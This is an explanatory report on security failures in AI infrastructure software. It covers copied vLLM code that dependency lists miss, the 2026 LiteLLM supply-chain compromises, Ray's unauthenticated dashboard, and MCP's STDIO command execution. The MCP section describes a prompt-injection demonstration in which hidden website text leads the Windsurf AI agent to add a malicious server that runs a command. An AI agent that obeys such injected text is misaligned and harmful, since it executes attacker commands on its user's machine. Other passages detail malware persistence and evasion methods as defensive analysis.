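Suppose the firm that sells the retailer's chatbot uses an inference server that contains a file copied from vLLM, but does not install vLLM. The firm's package manager tracks only the packages that the server declares as dependencies. The copied file has no package name or version of its own, so it counts as part of the server, and an SBOM built from the package list will not list vLLM. The KTH researchers' count of the AI dependency tree also misses such copies, because they traced only declared dependencies.

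When a CVE for vLLM appears, the firm searches its SBOM and finds nothing. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) lists only vLLM versions 0.5.2 to 0.8.5.post1 as affected, so the firm can't learn about the copied code there either. Even a perfect repair in vLLM would have changed only vLLM's files. Someone has to notice the copy and repair it separately, and the copy then needs its own CVE before other users can find the flaw by searching. The flaws that Oligo reported in SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had no CVEs. The firm's SBOM would probably list pyzmq, but pyzmq had no CVE for this problem because its method worked as intended.

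The developers who copy a file are in the best position to prevent this because they know where it came from. They can record its origin and follow security notices for the original project. SPDX, a common SBOM format, can describe individual files and fragments of code, but somebody has to enter the information. A comment such as "Adapted from vLLM" gives credit and can help researchers trace the code, but ordinary dependency tools ignore it.

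An integrator can also look for copies without knowing their history. Searching for `recv_pyobj` and the standard pickle-loading functions is more useful than comparing file hashes, which finds only exact copies. The search finds the dangerous operation whether a developer copied it or wrote it from scratch. It takes minutes, but working out which of the calls can receive a stranger's data takes longer. That is still realistic for a firm that relies on one or two inference servers.

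### What developers report and what they can fix

Unsafe deserialisation also comes up often when developers discuss security. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, published in December 2025, started with Hugging Face models that had at least one like and one download. Its Adelaide University researchers followed links from those models to GitHub and collected about 2.2 million discussions from the connected projects. Only about 1 percent contained security keywords, but a trained classifier identified 14 percent, or 312,868, as security-related. The researchers labelled the problems and proposed solutions by hand in a random sample of 753 of these, 368 from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub.

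They sorted the problems into 32 types and the solutions into 24, under four themes.

| Theme | Typical problems | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| System and software | Incompatible files, unsafe code execution, exposed services | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | Outdated or malicious packages, excessive access rights | 339 | 289 |
| Model | Prompt injection, harmful generated code | 164 | 33 |
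| Data | Leaked personal data, contaminated training data | 77 | 6 |

Discussions contained about 85 mentions of a solution for every 100 mentions of a problem with external tools, compared with 20 for models and 8 for data. These ratios don't measure the share of problems solved, because one discussion could contain several problems or solutions, and the solutions included suggestions and workarounds that may not have been tried. A developer can usually upgrade or replace a package with a known flaw, but for a model that follows injected instructions, developers mostly suggested rewording prompts or filtering the output, which leaves the model unchanged.

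Unsafe deserialisation accounted for 85 mentions. Developers had concrete fixes, such as switching to safetensors or requiring an explicit setting before a program would load a pickle. They also discussed sandboxing, which confines a program to limit the damage it can do, but because it was complicated, few projects adopted it.

Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about one in a thousand, were linked to a CVE. The researchers defined security broadly to include accidental crashes, and compatibility problems were the largest group in their sample. Many of these problems would never qualify for a CVE, so the figures don't show that CVE records miss 99.9 percent of AI vulnerabilities. But developers also used these discussions to warn each other about real dangers. In one, a user of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, reported that people who had copied a network setting without understanding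 it had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the internet.

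## LiteLLM: one AI gateway library compromised twice in 2026

The harmful code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI models, was deliberate, unlike the accidental flaws in redis-py and the inference servers. In March 2026 attackers stole a publishing credential and uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, bypassing the project's release pipeline. LiteLLM, the company that develops the library, rebuilt the pipeline to prevent a repeat. In October an attacker took control of the new pipeline and used it to build, sign and publish a third malicious version.

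### Why a gateway holds so many keys

The firm that sells the retailer's chatbot might use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each provider has its own request format and gives the firm a secret key. Anyone who has the key can use the provider's models, and the provider bills the firm. An AI gateway is a server between the firm's programs and these providers. A program sends the gateway a request in one standard format. The gateway checks that the program may use the model and has money left in its budget, adds the provider's key, converts the request to the provider's format and sends it on. It then converts the answer back to the standard format and records the cost.

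In normal use this improves security, because the provider keys stay in one place and the firm's other programs never see them. But the gateway needs the keys to work, so a break-in there is much worse than one in any other program. LiteLLM's gateway, which it calls a proxy, stores them in a database. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, points out that an intruder on this one server gets the keys to every model account behind it. Developers can also build LiteLLM into their own program as a library, and that program then holds the keys.

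Criminals use such keys for "LLMjacking", running AI models on someone else's account at the owner's expense. Some gateways are open to this even without a supply-chain attack. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

### March: a hijacked security scanner

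The March attack began in a different project. TeamPCP, a criminal group, had been planting malicious code in open-source tools since late 2025. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, cited in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026), the group puts malware into a tool that programmers use and steals credentials from those who install it. Some of those programmers publish tools of their own, and the group uses their credentials to add malware to those tools too.

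Trivy is an open-source tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Its GitHub project had a badly configured workflow, a set of automated steps that ran when an outsider proposed a change to the code. Akamai (2026) reports that an attacker exploited the workflow to steal an access token and that TeamPCP used the token three weeks later, on 19 March. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group published a malicious Trivy release and redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy inside GitHub workflows. Tags are labels that their owner can move, so a project that had chosen a fixed version of trivy-action by its tag could still receive the attackers' code.

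LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its release pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explained how this let the attackers in. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it ran the hijacked version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read whatever the publishing step could. That environment held permanent credentials for PyPI and for the registries where LiteLLM publishes the Docker images that many users run. Once the attackers had these credentials, they no longer needed the pipeline to publish.

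At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Neither had a matching release on GitHub, where the source code was still clean.

Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for remote logins, and other secrets. They encrypted what they found and sent it to servers whose names resembled those of LiteLLM and a security company. Version 1.82.7 did this only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. Version 1.82.8 also added a file ending in `.pth` to Python's package folder. Python reads such files every time it starts and can run code in them, so any Python program on the machine would launch the malware.

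Trend Micro, a security company, found that the campaign did not specifically target AI systems. LiteLLM was affected because it depended on a poisoned tool, but its users' keys made it especially valuable to the attackers.

### How people found the March versions

A bug in the malware exposed it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a company engineer investigated a crashed computer. An MCP plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor, had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The `.pth` file started a second Python process, which read the same file and started a third, and the processes multiplied until the machine crashed. FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI and emailed the maintainers. Warning other users was harder because hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion on GitHub and someone using the owner's account closed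 it.

PyPI can quarantine a package, which stops people from installing it while staff investigate. Accounts differ on how long PyPI took to quarantine LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from the first upload, and FutureSearch gives 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, including the 79 minutes before the first user report.

The longer figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine itself and counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Users normally install about 1,700 copies of LiteLLM a minute across all versions, or only 68,000 in 40 minutes. A firm that checked its records for only the first 40 minutes could therefore have missed an infection. LiteLLM told users to check everything they had installed until 16:00 UTC, by which time the company and PyPI had deleted both versions.

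### What the figure of 2,500 organisations means

On 11 August the security company CloudSEK published a dataset of more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines affected by the March attack. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) explains that CloudSEK reconstructed the dataset from stolen data the attackers had left in public.

The dataset therefore records exposure. An organisation in it probably had secrets on a machine that ran the malware, but that does not show that anyone used them to break in, or that they still worked when somebody tried. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes that the malicious releases "may have exposed" credentials. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports that the group's whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations.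 That campaign involved hundreds of tools, so this figure and the 2,500 for LiteLLM alone must measure different things.

The day after the attack, LiteLLM published a user's scripts that searched build logs for the two version numbers. Organisations could use them to check whether they had installed the packages, without waiting five months for CloudSEK. The search worked only for organisations that had kept their logs and knew to look for LiteLLM, a library they might never have chosen themselves.

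On 26 August Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The charges came two months before the second attack on LiteLLM. The perpetrator of that attack was still unidentified when LiteLLM published its analysis.

### The new pipeline

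Within three days of the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its publishing credentials and pinned the GitHub workflow tools it used. It also removed about 6,000 old branches (parallel copies of the code) that an intruder might misuse. It paused releases and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline.

To fix what had gone wrong, LiteLLM began running security scans and tests in isolated environments and keeping its release process in a separate repository, so a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which lets a project specify which workflow may upload its packages. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity and PyPI issues a short-lived token, so there is no permanent token to steal.

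LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images with Cosign, a tool that lets users check where an image came from, and made published version tags unchangeable. Only an authorised engineer could start a release, and approving it required a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office.

Over the following months, the company commissioned an outside audit and began paying researchers for reports of flaws. In August, Dholakia and Jaffer announced 79 security fixes and the appointment of a director of security. These fixes mostly improved the program that users run, but the October attacker entered through LiteLLM's own internal systems.

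### October: a key left active since May

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's reconstruction of the attack. It replaced status updates from the first days, some of which were wrong.

On 27 May 2026 LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key. It therefore remained usable for more than four months by anyone who had already copied it.

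The platform needed access to GitHub to propose its code changes. LiteLLM could have given it a separate account with permission to do only that. Instead, the platform used a login token from the account of the GitHub organisation's owner, which could change every repository the company had. In *May Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer had presented the platform as the company's "biggest bet yet", while the October analysis calls it an experimental project.

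On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and extract the token. GitHub normally asks users to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but it did not do so for this token, which the owner had obtained after a full two-factor login. The attacker then added workflows to internal repositories to send out any secrets the build system could read. This gave the attacker the login tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, as well as access to other internal systems, where the attacker searched mainly for more keys to AI models.

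The attacker next targeted the release repository, trying to change its pipeline to fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. The release repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off and then made the change.

The pipeline still required approval for each release, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the office device to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker started one with the first engineer's token and approved it with the second's. LiteLLM thinks the attacker could have removed the original rule with the owner's token but preferred a method that left fewer suspicious log entries.

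### What version 1.107.0 did

The pipeline published LiteLLM 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The company noticed shortly before 13:00, and downloads from PyPI stopped at 13:23. The Docker images remained available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry. Until then, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` also pointed to the malicious image, so users could receive it without choosing 1.107.0.

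The malware again used Python's startup process, so it ran whenever Python started, even if the program in use had nothing to do with LiteLLM. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a `.pth` file that stole credentials and a second startup file that opened a backdoor. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, written for Microsoft by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), analyses the same mechanism. The malware took the provider keys from the proxy's database, as well as cloud logins, browser passwords and the access tokens of AI programming tools.

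In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reported that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Automated builds inflate this figure, so it is not a count of victims. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use, which Wiz recognised as a pattern of LLMjacking. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

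To recover, users had to delete the malicious startup files before installing a clean version, because the installation might not remove them. They also had to replace every password and key that the affected machine could reach, including those for accounts unrelated to AI.

### Which safeguards worked

| Safeguard | What it was meant to stop | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy scan before release | Releases with known vulnerabilities | In March the hijacked scanner gave attackers access to the publishing credentials |
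| Isolated build steps | A compromised tool reading publishing credentials | Closed the March route, but the October attacker entered with an owner's token |
| Trusted Publishing | Uploads with a stolen permanent PyPI token | LiteLLM adopted it after March; in October the approved workflow made the upload, so PyPI accepted it |
| Approval rules on the release repository | Unauthorised changes to the pipeline | Blocked the October attacker until the owner's token switched them off |
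| Approval from a device in the office | Releases by someone with stolen online credentials | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week; an owner's token could also have removed it |
| Two-factor login | Use of a stolen password | The stolen token came from a completed login, so GitHub did not ask for a second factor |
| Cosign signatures | Images from outside the official pipeline | The official pipeline signed the malicious release |
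| Unchangeable version tags | Replacement of an image after its release | Earlier versions stayed clean, but `latest` and similar tags moved to the malicious one |
| Removal from PyPI | Further downloads | Worked both times, but only after tens of thousands of downloads |
| Version pinning by users | Automatic installation of a new release | Protected users who kept an earlier version |

The safeguards from March closed the route that TeamPCP had used and forced the October attacker to steal several credentials and change protected settings. But an owner's token could override many of them, so they were much less independent of each other than the long list makes them seem.

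### What a valid signature proves

After the March attack, some commentators expected too much from Trusted Publishing. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, said that it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* said that it "would have prevented this", but explained more carefully that a stolen PyPI token would not have been enough. The attackers would instead have had to compromise LiteLLM's GitHub workflow, as the October attacker did.

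Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the commands for checking LiteLLM's current Docker images. The commands name one workflow file in LiteLLM's release repository and the GitHub service that confirms the workflow's identity. Cosign then checks that this workflow signed these exact bytes, but not whether the workflow fetched its code from the right place or whether the people who approved the release were who they appeared to be. In October the attacker changed where the code came from, and everything after that step ran as usual.

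In October LiteLLM still signed its images with a stored key, which it replaced two days after the attack. Since 15 November it has used keyless signing, in which the workflow receives a temporary certificate for each release. This leaves no stored key to steal, but if an attacker again changed where the official workflow gets its code, the malicious image would still carry a valid signature.

Signatures would have been more useful in March, because the attackers uploaded those packages directly and could not have produced a record showing that LiteLLM's workflow had made them. LiteLLM's account does not support Cesarano and Monperrus's treatment of the early 2026 attack as a case of a legitimate build system signing malicious packages. The October attack is a much better example of the danger they describe.

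Comparing each package with the project's public source code should have exposed both attacks. The March packages contained code that was missing from GitHub, and the October pipeline took its code from somewhere other than GitHub. LiteLLM checked earlier releases this way, one by one, after the March attack. Few users would do this before each update. A registry or an independent service could do it for everyone, although differences introduced by normal builds would complicate the work.

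### Users who pinned versions and users who did not

Whether a user received the March malware depended largely on the version requirement in their dependency file. The requirement `litellm==1.80.0` installed exactly that version, while `litellm>=1.80` installed the newest version available, which for a few hours was the malicious one.

FutureSearch examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 2,054 (88 percent) allowed a malicious version. Most of these set only a minimum version. The other 283 either named one exact version or set a maximum below 1.82. The count excluded packages that depended on LiteLLM only through another package, so the full number of exposed packages was higher.

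These figures show which versions the packages allowed, not which versions users installed. A firm with a lockfile from before the attack was safe regardless, as long as it did not update the file during the attack. PyPI compared the malicious downloads with normal traffic and estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version.

In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe only because its dependencies had fixed versions. Someone who concluded that the image was the safer way to install LiteLLM, and used the `latest` tag, would have received the malware in October. Fixing a version by its tag is also unreliable if attackers can move the tag to different code, as they did with trivy-action. This is why PyPI recommends that workflows refer to a commit hash, which nobody can move.

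Pinning a version can leave a firm without later security fixes. In March LiteLLM advised users to stay on 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer release. Version 1.82.6 was free of malware, but LiteLLM later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 contained a flaw in how the proxy checked keys, which could let an attacker interfere with its database. Stable releases before 1.83.7 also lacked the fix for a command-injection flaw in the proxy's MCP support. A firm that pinned 1.82.6 and never updated avoided the credential theft in March but kept both vulnerabilities.

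PyPI suggests a dependency cooldown, in which the package manager ignores any version less than, say, three days old. This gives others time to find malware. A three-day wait would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM versions. Urgent security fixes need to bypass the delay, and the update tools Dependabot and Renovate allow this by default. A cooldown works only if somebody examines new releases before most people install them. PyPI relies on security researchers who scan uploads, but in March the malware was discovered because a user installed it and the computer crashed.

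### Who could have prevented each failure

Trivy's maintainers had the first chance to stop the March attack. They could have done so by keeping a powerful token out of a workflow that outsiders could trigger. LiteLLM had no control over that, but it could have pinned Trivy and kept the scanner away from the publishing credentials. Either measure would probably have protected its users, and both were ordinary enough that the company had begun introducing them within three days.

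LiteLLM bears most of the responsibility for the October compromise. It already knew that the exposed master key needed to be revoked. Giving an experimental tool the owner's token was arguably the more serious error. Companies will sometimes leak a key, but this leak would have done far less damage if the platform had used an account that could only propose changes. The relaxed approval rule made the attack easier to hide, though it probably did not change the outcome.

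The company that runs LiteLLM has paying customers, engineers and a director of security. Depierre's argument that users cannot treat a volunteer as a supplier, the usual defence of open-source maintainers, therefore does not fit it. Enterprise customers received a separate private release, which the October attack did not affect. Users of the free version depended on the public pipeline and had no say in how the company ran it.

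GitHub could have limited the damage by requiring a fresh identity check before a token could remove protections from a repository. PyPI could have acted faster in March, when 72 minutes passed between the first report and the quarantine. It receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so its staff cannot inspect everything by hand. It has since described a system that can automatically quarantine a package based on reports from trusted researchers. That system handled the next TeamPCP attack, on a package from the communications company Telnyx, but the quarantine still came almost two hours after the first report.

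It would be unfair to blame the developers of all 2,054 packages that allowed the malicious versions. Developers usually permit a range of LiteLLM versions because a library that requires one exact version can conflict with another that requires a different one. The integrator that assembles the final product, in this example the chatbot firm, is the right party to pin every version in a lockfile because doing so doesn't create conflicts for anyone else.

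Deployers can replace the default master key, keep the gateway off the public internet and set spending limits on their model accounts. These steps would not have kept the malware out, but they would have reduced what an attacker could do with the stolen keys.

### What LiteLLM changed after October

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure the attacker had not reached. It assumed the attacker had taken every credential the company owned and began revoking all of them, including those for outside services. This response was much broader than the one in May, when the company had tried to revoke only the keys it knew were exposed.

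LiteLLM moved to keyless signing in November. It also completed another outside audit and announced a private registry for early access to the most serious fixes (LiteLLM, 2026). The broad revocation of credentials addresses the October attack most directly, because the attacker relied on old credentials at almost every step. The protection will last only if LiteLLM also stops giving its internal tools tokens that can override the release rules.

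## Ray and MCP: when makers say a dangerous behaviour is intended

LiteLLM's makers never disputed that its malicious releases were a failure, but the makers of Ray and MCP responded to security reports by saying that their software was working as intended and that users had to keep attackers away. Both are widely used. Ray is an open-source framework for spreading AI work over many machines, and MCP is the protocol that connects AI applications to outside tools. Both are designed to run commands, so the disputes were about who should control access to that ability. Criminals have been attacking Ray since 2023, and its maker eventually added a login. Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change how MCP starts programs.

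### Why Ray had no login

Ray is software that divides work, such as training a model, between the machines in a cluster. A web dashboard on one of the machines accepts jobs. To submit a job, a data scientist sends the dashboard a request containing a command, such as `python train.py`, and Ray runs it with access to the cluster's data and graphics processors. Until November 2025, the open-source version had no way to check who had sent a request, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run any command.

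Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox discovered the flaw in Ray in August 2023, and attackers were exploiting it by September, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. The flaw's severity score is 9.8 out of 10.

Anyscale, which develops Ray and sells a hosted version of it, responded to this and four other reports in November 2023 in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). The company said it had fixed the other four but called them bugs, not vulnerabilities. One of them let an attacker run code by sending the dashboard a malformed web address. Anyscale argued that anyone able to send that request could have submitted the same code as a job, so the bug gave the attacker no extra power. It said Ray's security boundary lay outside the cluster, and users had to keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. Anyscale therefore did not consider the missing login "a vulnerability, or even a bug".

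Anyscale also had a practical reason for leaving out a login. It feared that users would rely on one and neglect to isolate their networks. But it accepted that others might reasonably disagree, and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

The argument holds only if everyone who can reach the dashboard is supposed to run code on the cluster. That may be true in a small research lab with its own closed network. It is false on the public internet and often false inside a company, where most employees have no reason to control the training machines. Anyscale's hosted service already required a login, so the company saw some value in having one.

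The disagreement also made the flaw harder to manage. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* marks the entry as disputed and includes Anyscale's position that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. A firm that found the CVE in its systems had no corrected version to install, so it had to check its network settings, which an SBOM does not record.

### The attacks on Ray

In March 2024 Oligo, the security company that later reported the ShadowMQ flaws, described a campaign it named ShadowRay. Attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers that were open to the internet. They stole passwords, keys and data, and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. A researcher quoted by TechTarget warned that previously run commands could also reveal secrets. Anyscale continued to describe the missing login as a design decision.

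A new group was attacking Ray by November 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) tracked the group for Oligo and describe its attacks in *ShadowRay 2.0*. To find machines that would run their commands, the attackers sent jobs to addresses across the internet, each telling the receiving machine to contact a server they were watching. They then submitted a job that listed every machine in the cluster and used Ray's scheduling feature to run their malware on each one. When a command failed, they could read the error message in the dashboard and correct the next attempt.

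The malware checked how many processors the cluster had and used about 60 percent of them, probably to avoid notice. It disguised its processes as ordinary parts of Linux and hid its use of the graphics processors from Ray's monitoring. Every 15 minutes, infected machines fetched the latest version of the malware from GitLab, a code-hosting site. The malware also shut down cryptominers that rival criminals had installed. Some of the code had the tidy comments and redundant messages typical of a language model's output.

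GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, after a report from Oligo. Five days later the attackers were using GitHub, and when they lost their repository there on 17 November, they opened another the same day. Removing the places that hosted the malware therefore achieved little while the Ray dashboards remained open.

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000 in one passage and more than 200,000 in another, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They had confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, so neither figure is a count of victims. Even so, a great many users had not isolated their clusters, although Anyscale had been telling them to for two years.

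### What Anyscale changed

Anyscale announced a login for Ray on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's report. The work must have started before the report, since three days is too short to build it, but the login still came almost two years after the company's promise. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that the cluster and its users share a secret token. Ray's programs attach the token to every request, and the cluster drops any request without it.

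Ray's *Token Authentication* states that the login was off by default in version 2.52.0, the first to include it. The announcement had called it "opt-out", which would mean that it was on unless a user turned it off. The login was still off by default in August 2026. Users who had ignored the advice to isolate their networks needed it most but were unlikely to turn it on.

Another reason to change the default came the same month. On 17 August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes how the flaw worked. Ray tried to block commands from web pages by rejecting requests labelled as coming from a browser, but in Firefox and Safari a page's code could change that label.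 Attackers could combine this with DNS rebinding, a trick that makes a browser treat the attacker's website and a program on the user's own computer as the same site. A developer running Ray on a laptop then only had to open a malicious page, or see a malicious advertisement, for the attacker to run commands on the laptop.

The attack worked even if the laptop was kept off the public internet, because the developer's own browser delivered the command. A token would have stopped it, since the page could not read or guess the token. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw and added the optional login. Saglam now described isolation and authentication as complementary, and said Anyscale was working to turn the login on by default.

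Ray's documentation describes the change in two steps. From version 2.59, a script that starts Ray on a single machine creates a token automatically. A cluster started from the command line still runs without a login if no token exists, but displays a warning. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters, including multi-machine ones. This takes some work because every machine and every program that connects to the cluster needs the same token. The tokens never expire, and someone listening on an unencrypted connection can steal one, so Anyscale's old concern about relying too heavily on a login still has some basis.

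Integrators could secure Ray without waiting for Anyscale. Red Hat added network isolation and authenticated access around Ray clusters in version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform and made them the default. Deployers who put an open dashboard on the internet ignored a clear warning and bear part of the responsibility. But Anyscale could protect all of them at once by adding a login, which did not stop Ray from working.

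### How MCP starts a local server

In MCP, the host contains a separate client for each server it uses. The client manages the connection and carries the model's requests and the server's responses. It also fetches the server's tool list, which gives the name, description and expected inputs of every tool.

The server may run elsewhere and communicate over the web, or it may run on the same machine as the host. A local connection usually uses STDIO (standard input and output), the channels through which a program receives and returns text. The host starts the server as a new program, writes requests to its input and reads the replies from its output. This traffic doesn't cross a network, so an outsider has no open port to attack. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* recommends running its server locally for this reason, and STDIO is the default. Vault stores passwords and keys,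 so exposing it would be especially dangerous.

The host needs a command to start the server. Anthropic's software development kit (SDK), the library most developers use to add MCP to a Python program, takes this command from a setting called `StdioServerParameters`. A developer might set the command to `python` and the argument to `myapp.py`, and the SDK runs that program. If the command is `rm` and the arguments are `-rf /`, the SDK starts a program that tries to delete every file on the machine.

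The SDK can only check whether a program is an MCP server by starting it and trying to communicate with it. If the program is not an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but the command has already run.

This adds little danger for someone configuring an AI application on their own laptop, since they could type the same command into a terminal. The danger is much greater when a website lets visitors enter the configuration, because the command then runs on the website's server.

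### What OX Security reported

OX Security found the problem in GPT Researcher, a program that let users configure their own MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers noticed that any command they entered ran on the machine hosting the program. They first blamed an adapter GPT Researcher had taken from LangChain. But the adapter was passing the command unchanged to Anthropic's SDK, which ran it.

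OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published on 15 April 2026, called the behaviour a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. It reported more than 30 disclosures to individual projects and listed ten CVE entries. It also reported that the researchers had run commands on six companies' live platforms.

| Product | CVE | Who could choose the command | Status given by OX |
|---|---|---|---|
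| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Someone using its web interface | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A logged-in user | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Anyone who could reach its interface | Reported |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Anyone who could reach its interface | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Anyone who registered an account | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Anyone who could reach its interface | Reported |
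| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Anyone who could reach its interface | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Someone who got around its list of allowed commands | Warning |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Someone who placed text where its AI agent would read it | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Someone who altered the connection type in a request | Patched |

Bisheng and Jaaz have the same identifier, so the list contains only nine different ones, and one of the two entries is probably a mistake. All nine are for products built with MCP, not for the SDK itself. A firm that searched its SBOM for flaws in the SDK would therefore have found none of them, just as a search for flaws in pyzmq would have missed ShadowMQ.

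The same weakness arose in several ways. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, let people add MCP servers through its settings page. OX Security found that any visitor could get the session token needed for this without logging in. LangFlow then passed the visitor's configuration to the SDK. The researchers reported this on 11 January, but the maintainers did not directly acknowledge it until 18 March.

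Letta, a platform for building AI agents with memory, appeared safer because its website offered only web connections to MCP servers, but its own server still accepted STDIO. The researchers logged in, tested a connection, intercepted the request their browser sent, and changed the connection type to STDIO. Letta's production server then ran their command.

Windsurf, an AI code editor, runs on the programmer's machine, and its AI agent could edit the file that lists MCP servers. In OX's demonstration, the programmer copied a harmless-looking prompt from a malicious website, but the site showed Windsurf different text. This text made the agent add a new server to the file, and Windsurf ran the server's command without asking. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack because the programmer didn't have to approve anything, though they did have to visit the site and copy the prompt.

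### Where 150 million downloads and 200,000 servers come from

OX claimed in its headline that the design exposed more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers to complete takeover. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that supports OX's case and promotes its author's own security tool, gives some of the underlying figures. They include 73 million downloads of Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. These three add up to 152 million, which is probably how OX reached its total. But OX's page for the full report attributes the 150 million to the MCP SDKs in four programming languages.

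If OX added these figures together, it counted some installations twice. FastMCP uses the SDK, so installing it can add one download to each total. Automated builds also inflate the totals. In July 2026, Anthropic reported monthly SDK downloads far above OX's whole figure, but this does not mean that attackers could take over that many machines. A program that uses the SDK is vulnerable in the way OX describes only if an attacker can influence the command.

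The number of servers is based on a search with Shodan, which finds devices and services on the public internet. According to flyingpenguin, the search found 7,374 vulnerable servers. OX's announcement calls them "publicly accessible" and does not explain how OX got from that number to 200,000, about 27 times as many. The smaller number is a better starting point, but it is not a count of successful attacks. The report's strongest evidence is that the researchers ran commands on real products.

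### What Anthropic replied

OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. It proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin lists:

- The SDK would start only servers described in an approved file, called a manifest, instead of accepting any command.
- A list of permitted commands would block dangerous programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before passing changeable values to the launcher.
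- Marketplaces for MCP servers would require security information signed by a verified developer.

Anthropic declined to make them. In a reply that OX published and flyingpenguin quotes, the company called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and the design "a secure default". According to OX, Anthropic considered checking inputs the developer's job. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that most of this account comes from OX. According to VentureBeat, the only word Anthropic had put on the record was "expected", and the company had issued no public statement.

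ITPro quotes another reply, in which Anthropic rejected the report because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reasoning makes sense for a code editor that asks before changing its configuration, but not for LangFlow, where the attacker needed nobody's permission. Anthropic was therefore probably responding to a different part of OX's findings.

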